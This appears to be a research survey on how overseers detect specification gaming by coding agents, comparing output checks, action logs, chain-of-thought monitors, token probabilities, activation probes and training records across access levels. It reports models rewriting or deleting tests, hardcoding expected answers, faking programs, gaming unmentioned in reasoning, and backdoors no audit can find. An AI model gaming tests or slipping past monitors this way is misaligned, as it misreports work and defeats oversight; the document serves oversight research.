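# Which Oversight Signals Require Access to an AI Model's Internals, and Who Should Have That Access

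## Specification gaming, oversight signals and levels of access

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands on a computer. Suppose a programmer gives one a broken program and asks it to make the program's failing tests pass. The agent tries several repairs, but none of them works. It then changes the expected answers in the test file to match what the broken program produces. It reruns the tests and accurately reports that they all pass, but the program is still broken.

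Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated measure of a task while defeating the task's purpose. The term predates coding agents. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected about 60 cases, including a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it.

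The test-rewriting agent is also a real case. Anthropic described it in February 2025 in the system card (a public report on a model's testing) for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. The model sometimes returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests to fit its code.

Anyone who oversees such a model, whether a customer, the developer's safety staff, an outside auditor or a regulator, has to use observable evidence, called oversight signals, to infer whether it is gaming its task. Some signals are visible to any user. Others exist only on the developer's servers, and outsiders can see them if the developer agrees or the law requires it.

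### How training produces the behavior

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score often depends only on whether the tests pass.

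Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at a hard task. Four repair the program and two rewrite the tests, and all six score 1. The other 94 score 0. The algorithm uses only the score, so it makes all six more likely. If the task is too hard for the model, or its tests contradict each other, no honest attempt scores 1, and training reinforces only rewriting the tests. That fits what Anthropic saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where gaming the tests typically followed repeated failures, particularly when the tests made conflicting demands. Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

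Models sometimes cheat on tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, even though they receive no reward for their scores. In a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR takes this as a sign that the models learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to tasks that look similar.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models, each made up of a model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of specification gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater inclination to game, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into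 the harder tasks to game them at all.

Their working definition is an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that neither developers nor users intended. They note that writers use "reward hacking" both narrowly, for exploits during training, and broadly, for any exploit. Below, "specification gaming" is the general term, and "reward hacking" means gaming that a model learns or shows in training.

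How often models game a specification depends heavily on the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing sets of coding problems to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. Although the prompt told GPT-5 to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, it passed 76% of the altered tasks built from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, and 2.9% of those built from short programming puzzles. Newer models game such tasks less often, but still frequently. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20% when the prompt warned against it.

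### What each signal would show

An overseer of the coding agent may want to know whether gaming happened, whether it was deliberate, and where it came from. "Deliberate" here means only that the model had worked out that its action went against what the user wanted, and took it anyway. Models can often tell when an action does this. When METR asked OpenAI's model o3 whether a cheating plan it had just produced kept to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. But o3 was asked after it had written the plan, so its answers are weaker evidence about what went on while it was writing.

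An overseer with access to the final code can compare the test file with the original and see the changed answers, or run new tests that the agent never had. *SpecBench* (2026) uses the second method. The agent works against visible tests, researchers hold back others that represent the true goal, and the gap between the two scores measures gaming. Rerunning the tests in the delivered folder would not reveal the cheating, because the agent could have changed them. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that standard coding benchmarks do roughly this when they score files that a cheating agent controls.

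Reading the code a model writes can reveal specification gaming better than running that code. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared held-out tests, an alarm on edits to test files, and a second language model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

A changed test file isn't always evidence of gaming, because tests are sometimes wrong and a good programmer corrects them. It is proof only when someone has designed the task to make it so, as Zhong and colleagues did. Occasionally the code alone is enough to identify gaming, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often left a comment marking the special case it had added for a particular test.

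The action log adds the order of commands, edits and test results. In the example, it would contain a series of failed repairs, then an edit to the test file, then a pass. That sequence is much harder to explain innocently than the edit alone. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the test script. Whoever runs the agent can keep such a log, but an auditor has to ask for the logs of someone else's runs.

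Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is "raw" if nobody has summarized or edited it. The coding agent's chain of thought might say that the repair is not working and that changing the expected values would be quicker, which would be strong evidence that the act was deliberate. Real examples are similarly explicit. In another *SysAdmin* task, GPT-5 Mini could not build the required program and faked one, after writing, "I will read the test file to craft a wrapper that satisfies its checks".

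A model's written reasoning is sometimes less useful for detecting specification gaming. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that under a faulty reward, a model's reasoning could shrink to short, uninformative phrases while its output still gamed the task. A more capable monitor helped only a little because the reasoning contained little to detect. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that reading the reasoning catches more than reading the actions alone, but warns against treating it as ground truth.

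Token probabilities are a more modest signal. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token before one is drawn. An ordinary user sees only the token that was drawn. Suppose the agent games a task in 1% of runs. An overseer who watches 100 runs has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no gaming at all. With the probabilities, the overseer can find the point in an honest run where the agent opened the program file and see how likely it was to open the test file instead. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main benefit: evaluators can directly estimate how a model tends to perform, with less noise than repeated sampling. This works best when the choice depends on a few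 tokens. If the agent can express the same trick in many different wordings, no single probability captures it. The probabilities also don't show why the agent favored one option.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes each token. One of the two main ways researchers use them is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects some property, such as deception or reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), for example, uses a probe that scores each case from 0 to 1, and sets the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of validation cases without reward hacking would exceed. At that setting, 10,000 runs of a coding agent without reward hacking would produce around 500 false alarms, so an alarm justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the model misbehaved. Probes are also fast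 enough to use while the model is still writing, as *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) does.

The other method is steering, which means strengthening or weakening an internal representation by changing the activations while the model runs, then observing how its behavior changes. Steering can test whether a representation affects behavior, while a probe only finds a correlation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used both methods in a case very close to the running example. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the activation pattern for each emotion. Then they gave the model coding tasks with requirements it could not meet. The "desperate" pattern was weak at first, rose with each failure, spiked as the model turned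 to a cheating solution and subsided once the tests passed. Strengthening this pattern made cheating more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it rarer. In some of the steered runs, the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a reader would have seen no sign of the pattern's influence.

Anthropic adds that none of this shows that the model feels anything. It doesn't quite show that the model breaks the rules deliberately either, because representing desperation is different from representing rule-breaking. Researchers also look in activations for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

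None of these signals shows where the trick came from. For that, an overseer needs the training records: the code that computed the reward, the attempts the model made, and the score each one received. If attempts that rewrote the tests scored 1, that is a strong lead. In the real case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, user testing missed the behavior because it was rare in normal use and mostly came after several failed attempts, but Anthropic's automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts before release. Training records do not guarantee an answer. When Anthropic later investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, it searched its training data for the source of one model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

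The table sets the signals side by side, using the access terms that the next part defines.

| Signal | Access needed | Did gaming happen? | Was it deliberate? | Where did it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final code | Black-box | Yes, given the original tests or fresh ones | Rarely, unless a comment marks the trick | No |
| Action log | Black-box for one's own runs, records access for other people's | Yes | Sometimes, from the order of events | No |
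| Raw chain of thought | Grey-box | Often | Often, if the model writes the plan out | Hints at most |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | No, only how likely it was | No | No |
| Activations | White-box | Probably, with some false alarms | In part | Little |
| Training records | Records access | Yes, for training runs | Only through reasoning text stored in them | Often |

### Levels of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI audits and adds a fourth category, outside-the-box access. An auditor with black-box access can choose inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including its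 weights, activations and gradients (which measure how the output would shift if a weight or an input changed slightly). It also allows the auditor to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). Outside-the-box access covers the model's code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

The last category is a different kind of access, not a higher level of it. An auditor with only this access cannot prompt the model, and an auditor who has the weights may know nothing about the training data. The paper also describes "de facto" white-box access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

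Later papers use the same names for the levels of access but draw the boundaries differently. Charnock and colleagues list raw chain of thought under black-box access. Casper and colleagues, who wrote before reasoning models were on sale, do not list it. Charnock and colleagues also classify fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues reserve white-box for evaluators who can also set the mathematical objective of the fine-tuning. They rate information about the model and the time allowed for the work on two separate scales.

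Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define the levels of access differently again, because they are concerned with investigations after something has gone wrong. In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has its own logs, prompts and records of the assistant's actions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this grey-box access, although the firm has never seen the model's probabilities or activations. The company that built the model has white-box access, which they define to include the training data. The regulator starts with only the outputs. The firm reaches its conclusions about the incident with medium confidence, the model's developer with high confidence and the regulator with low confidence. They also observe that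 the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to obtain.

Saying that an auditor had "grey-box access" could mean that it saw token probabilities, fine-tuned the model, or read a customer's logs. This ambiguity matters because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

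From here on, black-box access means only sending inputs and seeing final outputs and actions. Grey-box access adds partial access that the developer chooses to provide, such as raw chain of thought, token probabilities or limited fine-tuning. White-box access means full use of weights, activations and gradients, whether or not the auditor may take a copy away. "Records access" replaces the term "outside-the-box" and covers training data, reward code, run logs, internal test results and conversations with staff. "Model internals" means only weights, activations and gradients.

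Chain of thought is the most important signal to classify correctly. It is text, not an internal, but developers often withhold it, so it does not belong with the outputs that every user sees. Outsiders need the developer's consent to check it, but the developer can keep the weights on its own systems. METR and OpenAI tried this in 2025. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it over the hidden chains of thought from a subset of 2,752 queries that METR had earlier put to o3. OpenAI then sent METR 25 of them, the 15 that scored highest and 10 drawn at random from the rest. METR's staff read the flagged ones and confirmed that they contained such reasoning. An outside check on activations requires more from the developer, which must either run the auditor's tools alongside the weights on its own machines or let the weights leave its premises.

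## Arguments about what outputs alone can establish

Access to a model's activations is hard to arrange, so it matters how much an auditor can establish without it. Outputs are often enough when the auditor can check whether the model achieved the real goal of a task. The programmer whose agent rewrote the tests can find out that the program is still broken by running it on an ordinary input, without using a probe.

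*SpecBench* applies this idea to much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format to an entire operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the agent sees separate tests for joining two tables and for grouping rows, while a hidden test combines both in one query. The specification requires everything in the hidden tests, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. Every model could reach a near-perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests diverged sharply. For programs of more than 25,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 100 percentage points. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was really a table of memorized test inputs, and discovering this did not require access to the model's weights.

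Code is a convenient case because anyone can run it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) extends the approach beyond coding by building task environments with shortcuts whose use a program can detect with certainty.

Output tests also work without the developer's own analysis tools, and they apply in the same way to every model. Zhong and colleagues, for example, could give identical impossible tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba and rank the models on one scale. Researchers have to train a new probe for each model, however, and two probes with the same name may not measure the same thing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that behavioral tests are fast and cheap, which makes them a sensible way to decide what to examine more closely. The auditor still has to trust the developer that the model behind the interface is the one customers will get.

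Outputs are usually enough to show that a particular model gamed a particular task. Most auditors want to claim more, for instance that gaming is rare or that the developer has fixed it.

### How rare is rare?

Suppose an auditor runs the coding agent 300 times and sees no gaming. If the true rate of gaming were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but can't claim a smaller upper bound with the same confidence. For n clean runs, the upper bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, p ≈ ln(20)/n, or roughly 3/n.

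An audit that finds no gaming in 300 runs is compatible with up to about 10,000 gamed tasks if customers run the agent a million times. Lowering the bound on the gaming rate to one in a million would take three million clean runs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that an auditor needs ln(1/η)/ε independent runs to catch a behavior of frequency ε with probability 1 − η.

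Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. To forecast risk at larger scales, they estimate the probability that the model would misbehave on each test query, even if it didn't do so when tested. They then extrapolate from how the highest of these probabilities rise as they add queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But they mostly calculated those probabilities from token probabilities, because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so the version of the method that uses less compute needs grey-box access.

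Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behavior using only a model's outputs. They score each response for severity, keep the prompts that produced the worst responses, generate new prompts near those, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behavior with a probability of one in a thousand. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often a model produces absurdly long answers. The search relies on severity varying by degree, as length does, so it may not work for behavior such as editing a test file, which an agent either does or doesn't do. The resulting probability also applies only to an artificial mix of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate in deployment.

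### When tests differ from real use

The 3/n bound assumes that the test runs come from the same mix of situations as the deployed runs. Srivastava gives the example of someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip and buys a self-driving car whose tests included hardly any snow.

The same thing can happen with a coding agent that games a task only when the tests contradict each other. Suppose this is true of one in 10,000 of the auditor's tasks and one in five of one customer's. An audit of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including no such tasks. The auditor would then report a gaming rate below 0.3%, while the customer would see a rate of 20%.

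Better statistical methods can't fix this audit. Srivastava proves that when an auditor draws m tests at random, the worst-case expected error in the estimated risk is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where ε is how often the trigger occurs in tests, δ is how often it occurs in deployment, and L is how much worse the model behaves when it occurs. With the numbers above and L = 1, this minimum is about 4.5 percentage points. If the auditor instead chooses the inputs, for example by deliberately writing contradictory tests, the proven minimum shrinks to around ε/4, unless the trigger depends on a secret that the auditor can't guess.

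Small changes in instructions can greatly change a model's behavior. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's rate of gaming on one set of impossible puzzles from 92% to 1% by rewording the instructions. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

OpenAI addresses this by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. They use the rate of misbehavior in the new replies to predict the rate after release, then check the prediction against real use. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst miss for GPT-5.4 involved a form of gaming called "calculator hacking",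 in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their replay setup and the live system.

Replaying conversations doesn't solve the sampling problem either. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The method also depends on private chat logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Their graders normally read the chain of thought when looking for misaligned behavior, which most outsiders couldn't do. Without it, the error on those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.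 To check the claim that gaming will be rare in real use, outsiders would therefore benefit most from access to the developer's records, and access to internals may add little.

### Mistake or deliberate gaming?

A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just have a bug, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code*. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's Claude Code attempted 145 well-posed problems, and six of its solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers judged two of the six to be honest attempts, one to be reward hacking, and three to be heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work for many inputs without solving the problem. Three more heuristics passed all the hidden tests.

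This is a reason for caution about *SpecBench*, which counts the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, which a lack of skill would also produce.

Khalifa and colleagues had a second language model read the code and separate exploits from ordinary failures. Its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial (0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But such a judge can only assess what the code does, not whether the agent had worked out that the user would object. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) addresses that kind of question for agents that operate a computer. It examines the chain of thought for signs that the agent planned the harmful act rather than blundered into it. An audit that calls gaming deliberate therefore needs at least grey-box access in most cases. Experiments will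 have to determine whether it also needs access to activations.

### Cause and repair

Khalifa and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the cause of gaming was invisible in outputs. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by editing the puzzle or its test. When they trained eight models by reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. With the other six, they then tried fine-tuning first, using 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All had passed the test, but about 1.2% had passed by cheating.

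After the fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, so an auditor testing their outputs then would have found very little. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the cheating rates of two models rose to between 80% and 90%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the data and repeated the training on one of those two, its rate stayed near zero. Only someone with access to the training data could have made that comparison.

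Outputs are also a poor guide to whether a repair has worked. One of the trained models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated at the number puzzle almost entirely by disabling the test. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems where it had received no such training, its rate of gaming rose from 3% to 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and it usually did so by copying expected answers into the code. An auditor who rechecked only for the original trick could clear a model that still gamed tests in other ways. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to behave well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. If outputs show no gaming after a fix, that supports the claim that gaming has become rarer on the tasks tested, but not the claim that its cause is gone.

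### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. A query can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but evidence that no failure exists has to come from another source. They propose looking for that evidence inside the model.

Part of their case is that access to internals helps auditors search for failures. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model toward a failure, instead of waiting for a rare one to turn up. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which sometimes exposes problems that are hard to trigger through any input. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training almost entirely, so an auditor who is allowed to fine-tune can check whether the developer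 removed an ability or only suppressed it. These methods help auditors assess claims about rare failures and repairs.

Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computations represent, is meant to supply evidence that a behavior is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor could try many conversations and find no pandering to users' politics. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, because the model would then have nothing to base the pandering on.

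Their case for records is more practical. An auditor can learn from internal test results which questions the developer has already examined and how it reacted to the answers. With the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after a fix, the auditor can also judge the fix. For specification gaming, this looks like the stronger half of the argument, since chat logs and training data helped most with deployment rates and causes in the studies above.

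Casper and colleagues also think a weak audit can be worse than none, because it earns a developer undeserved trust. They want every audit to disclose what access the auditor had. They call more access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigor.

### Doubts about looking inside

Internals are hard to interpret, and some experts have lowered their expectations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda doubts that current lines of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, though he still sees internal methods as a useful supplement to external tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to narrower work that it can check on today's models. A reader's comment on the first article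 suggests that even if an auditor found deception by examining a model's internals, evidence that doesn't come from behavior might not convince anyone else.

A reading that shows no problem does not prove that a model is safe either. In the sycophancy example, the auditor can only report that the classifiers tried so far have failed, and a better one might succeed. Probes for gaming have the same weakness, since a probe that detects nothing may have missed the gaming.

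Srivastava quantifies how much a probe's quality matters. An auditor can estimate a model's risk to within an error e, with failure probability η, from 18·ln(12/η)/(γ²e²) samples, where γ is in effect the probe's recall minus its false positive rate. For a good probe with γ = 0.8, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence require about 1.5 million samples by this formula. The figure is conservative, but halving γ quadruples it. Srivastava also allows the white-box auditor, but not the black-box auditor, to draw samples from deployment, so part of the white-box advantage comes from better data rather than from access to the model's internals.

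The most general objection to relying on outputs alone comes from cryptography. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a secret input triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proved that a malicious developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the proof covers any kind of model if the auditor has only black-box access. If the auditor has full access, including the training data, the proof covers one specific type of model and assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Later theoretical work, such as *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), studies the same question for the kinds of model now in use.

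These proofs rule out the claim that inspecting a model can always establish whether it has hidden behavior. They matter much less for ordinary specification gaming. Someone designed these backdoors to be undetectable, whereas the coding agent learned to rewrite tests because its training rewarded that, and nobody was trying to hide it.

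## Controlled comparisons of output, reasoning and activation monitors

To measure how much more gaming an overseer catches with each extra signal, researchers need runs in which they already know whether the model gamed its task. They usually build the loophole themselves, let the model find it, and give the resulting runs to several monitors. A monitor is any automatic system that reads a signal and raises an alarm, often a second language model reading text and sometimes a probe.

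*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) used a language model to check coding agents' work for reward hacking. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), the model detected more reward hacking when it could read an agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. This is an outside auditor's basic experimental argument for requesting grey-box access.

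*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) separated the signals further by giving monitors the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or everything. It used three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the model answers a question with and without an added influence, such as a hint. If the hint changes the answer, the monitor has to find signs of its influence in the reasoning. In a process test, the monitor looks for the steps that a correct solution needs. In an outcome-property test, researchers independently label a property of the output, such as whether the model gamed an impossible coding task, and the monitor has to predict the label. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), by another group, applied six of these tests to 12 models, with monitors that read the reasoning but not the final answer.

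Intervention tests get the true label by comparing two sets of runs, so nobody has to judge whether a piece of reasoning looks suspicious. But a hint in the prompt is easy to spot when the reasoning mentions it, because the monitor only has to match the two. Real coding agents mostly learn to game during training, and their prompts contain no such hint.

### Gaming that the reasoning doesn't mention

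Yan and Hewitt removed the clue in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained two copies of the same model on the same prompts. One copy received a true reward, given for doing the task, and the other received a faulty reward, given for something else. Any difference between the copies therefore came from the reward.

They did this for three tasks. In the length task, the prompt set a word limit (909 words for the smallest model), and the faulty reward was for exceeding it. In the judging task, the model scored two responses that people had rated equally good, one written by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude. The true reward was for giving equal scores, and the faulty one was for scoring Gemini's response about 0.9 out of 1. In the coding task, each problem came with ten tests. The true reward was for passing all ten, and the faulty one was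 for passing at least one and failing at least one.

The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. On average, the copies with the faulty reward gamed the task in 87% of runs, and the control copies produced similar outputs in 5%. The monitor, a much newer OpenAI model, read the task and the reasoning but not the output, and flagged only 18% of the gamed runs.

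In their reasoning, the models kept describing the task as the prompt stated it. In the length task, they planned to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, since the reward depended only on their outputs.

In a further experiment, Yan and Hewitt gave the original, untrained models reasoning from the models that had learned to write too much. The original models then exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases. The reasoning steered them toward long answers, partly by listing many topics to cover, although a long answer was never a stated goal.

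An overseer who checked outputs would have done much better here. Counting words exposes the gaming in the length task, and running all ten tests exposes it in the coding task. The bias toward Gemini is harder to see in a single answer, because a score of 0.9 might be an honest opinion. But an auditor who gave the model 100 evenly matched pairs would see Gemini win nearly every time. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on reasoning alone, but it gives no reason to think that auditors need activations.

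### How the g-mean² score works

A fair score has to penalize both a monitor that flags everything and one that flags nothing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a simple form of such a score, which multiplies the monitor's recall by its specificity, the share of innocent cases it does not flag. The score is called g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two numbers. A perfect monitor scores 1, a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

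Guan and colleagues adjusted the score for intervention tests, because some of the gaming would have happened anyway. Yan and Hewitt use their version, treating the faulty reward as the intervention:

g-mean² = min(1, r/R) × √(s₁ × s₀), where R = (h₁ − h₀)/h₁

Here h₁ is the gaming rate in the model trained on the faulty reward, and h₀ is the rate in the control model. The monitor flags a share r of the first model's gamed runs. It correctly leaves unflagged a share s₁ of that model's honest runs and a share s₀ of all the control model's runs.

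Suppose the first model games 60% of coding tasks and the control model 15%, which is close to the actual results. Then R = (0.60 − 0.15)/0.60 = 0.75, so the faulty reward accounts for at least three quarters of the gaming. If the monitor flags 30% of the gamed runs, its adjusted recall is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. If it leaves 81% of the first model's honest runs and all of the control model's runs unflagged, the second factor is √(0.81 × 1) = 0.90. The score is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36.

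Yan and Hewitt measured an average score of 0.13, lower than a coin toss would get. The monitor failed mainly by not flagging cases where the model gamed the task, rather than by guessing. A monitor that rarely flags anything can have a low score and still be more useful than one that flags half of all honest work, so the score is best read alongside recall.

The adjustment can also overstate the monitor's recall. In the example, the monitor flags 30 of 100 gamed runs, and the faulty reward caused at least 75 of the 100. If all 30 flagged runs are among those 75, the monitor caught 40% of the gaming that the reward caused. But 25 of the flagged runs could have been gamed anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 5 of the 75, or about 7%. Fu and colleagues prove that the adjusted recall is only an upper bound and derive the matching lower bound. In one of their tests, a training method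 raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points but reduced the score based on the lower bound by 6.22, so whether a method seems to work can depend on which bound is used. For Yan and Hewitt's models, the problem arises only in the coding task, because the control models never gamed the other two.

### Training a model to state what its reward pays for

Yan and Hewitt then tried to make the reasoning informative again without telling the model what the loophole was. During the first round of training, they saved outputs and their rewards for 50 questions. They picked the five questions whose rewards varied most and asked another language model to make eight guesses about what was being rewarded. They put each guess into the prompt of an untrained model and kept the one that raised the model's reward most.

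They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same faulty reward. The prompt included the guess in half of the model's attempts, but the training update treated those attempts as though the model had written them without seeing it. This taught the model to state the aim on its own. Afterwards the monitor flagged 85% of cases instead of 18%. One coding model now wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution".

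The table gives averages over the three models.

| Task | Gaming, control model | Gaming, faulty reward | g-mean² before | g-mean² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Part of the small gain in coding comes from the way the score counts failures. A model that tried to write a partly broken program and failed all ten tests counts as honest, so a monitor that correctly identified its intention loses points. On a second score, which measures only whether the monitor can tell which reward the model trained on, the coding average rose from 0.17 to 0.82. False alarms on properly trained models also increased, most in the judging task. The method didn't stop the models from gaming, which they continued to do at an average rate of 79%.

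Only a developer can retrain a model this way, but the guessing step needs just a sample of training outputs and their rewards. For one model in the judging task, the guess was correct that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality". An auditor with the training records could run this step and learn which behavior the reward reinforces without access to the model's internals.

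### How a probe for reward hacking works

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao look for gaming in activations instead of text. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, they start with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Falcon, Llama and Qwen. They fine-tune one copy of each on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of examples in which a model games harmless tasks. The probe then works as follows:

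1. As a model writes, they record the activations for each token in its last four layers.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of thousands, turns each set of numbers into about 8,000 features, most of them zero.
3. They put the features on a common scale and compress them to the directions in which they vary most.
4. For each layer, a simple linear classifier estimates the probability that the activations came from the copy trained on gaming.
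5. They average the probabilities over all the tokens in the reasoning or answer, and then over the four layers. An average of 0.5 or more raises an alarm.

To test the probe on models it had not seen, Wilhelm and colleagues trained further copies on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% gaming examples. They report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and run from 0 to 1. On the copies trained entirely on gaming, the probe scored 0.961 for Llama, 0.903 for Falcon and 0.784 for Qwen. On the copies with 5% gaming examples, it scored 0.760, 0.907 and 0.897. The probe's signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but grew toward the end in Qwen, so a probe that samples only one part of the text could work on one model and fail on another.

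These F1 scores measure how well the probe agrees with GPT-4o, which read each answer and judged whether it gamed the task. They therefore can't show that activations reveal gaming that can't be detected from the outputs. If the probe flags an answer that GPT-4o found acceptable, the score counts this as an error even if the probe has correctly detected hidden gaming.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) touches on a related weakness in the probe's training. The training labels record which copy of the model wrote a text, not whether that text contains any gaming, so the probe could partly be detecting the style of the fine-tuning data.

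### Do internals catch what text misses?

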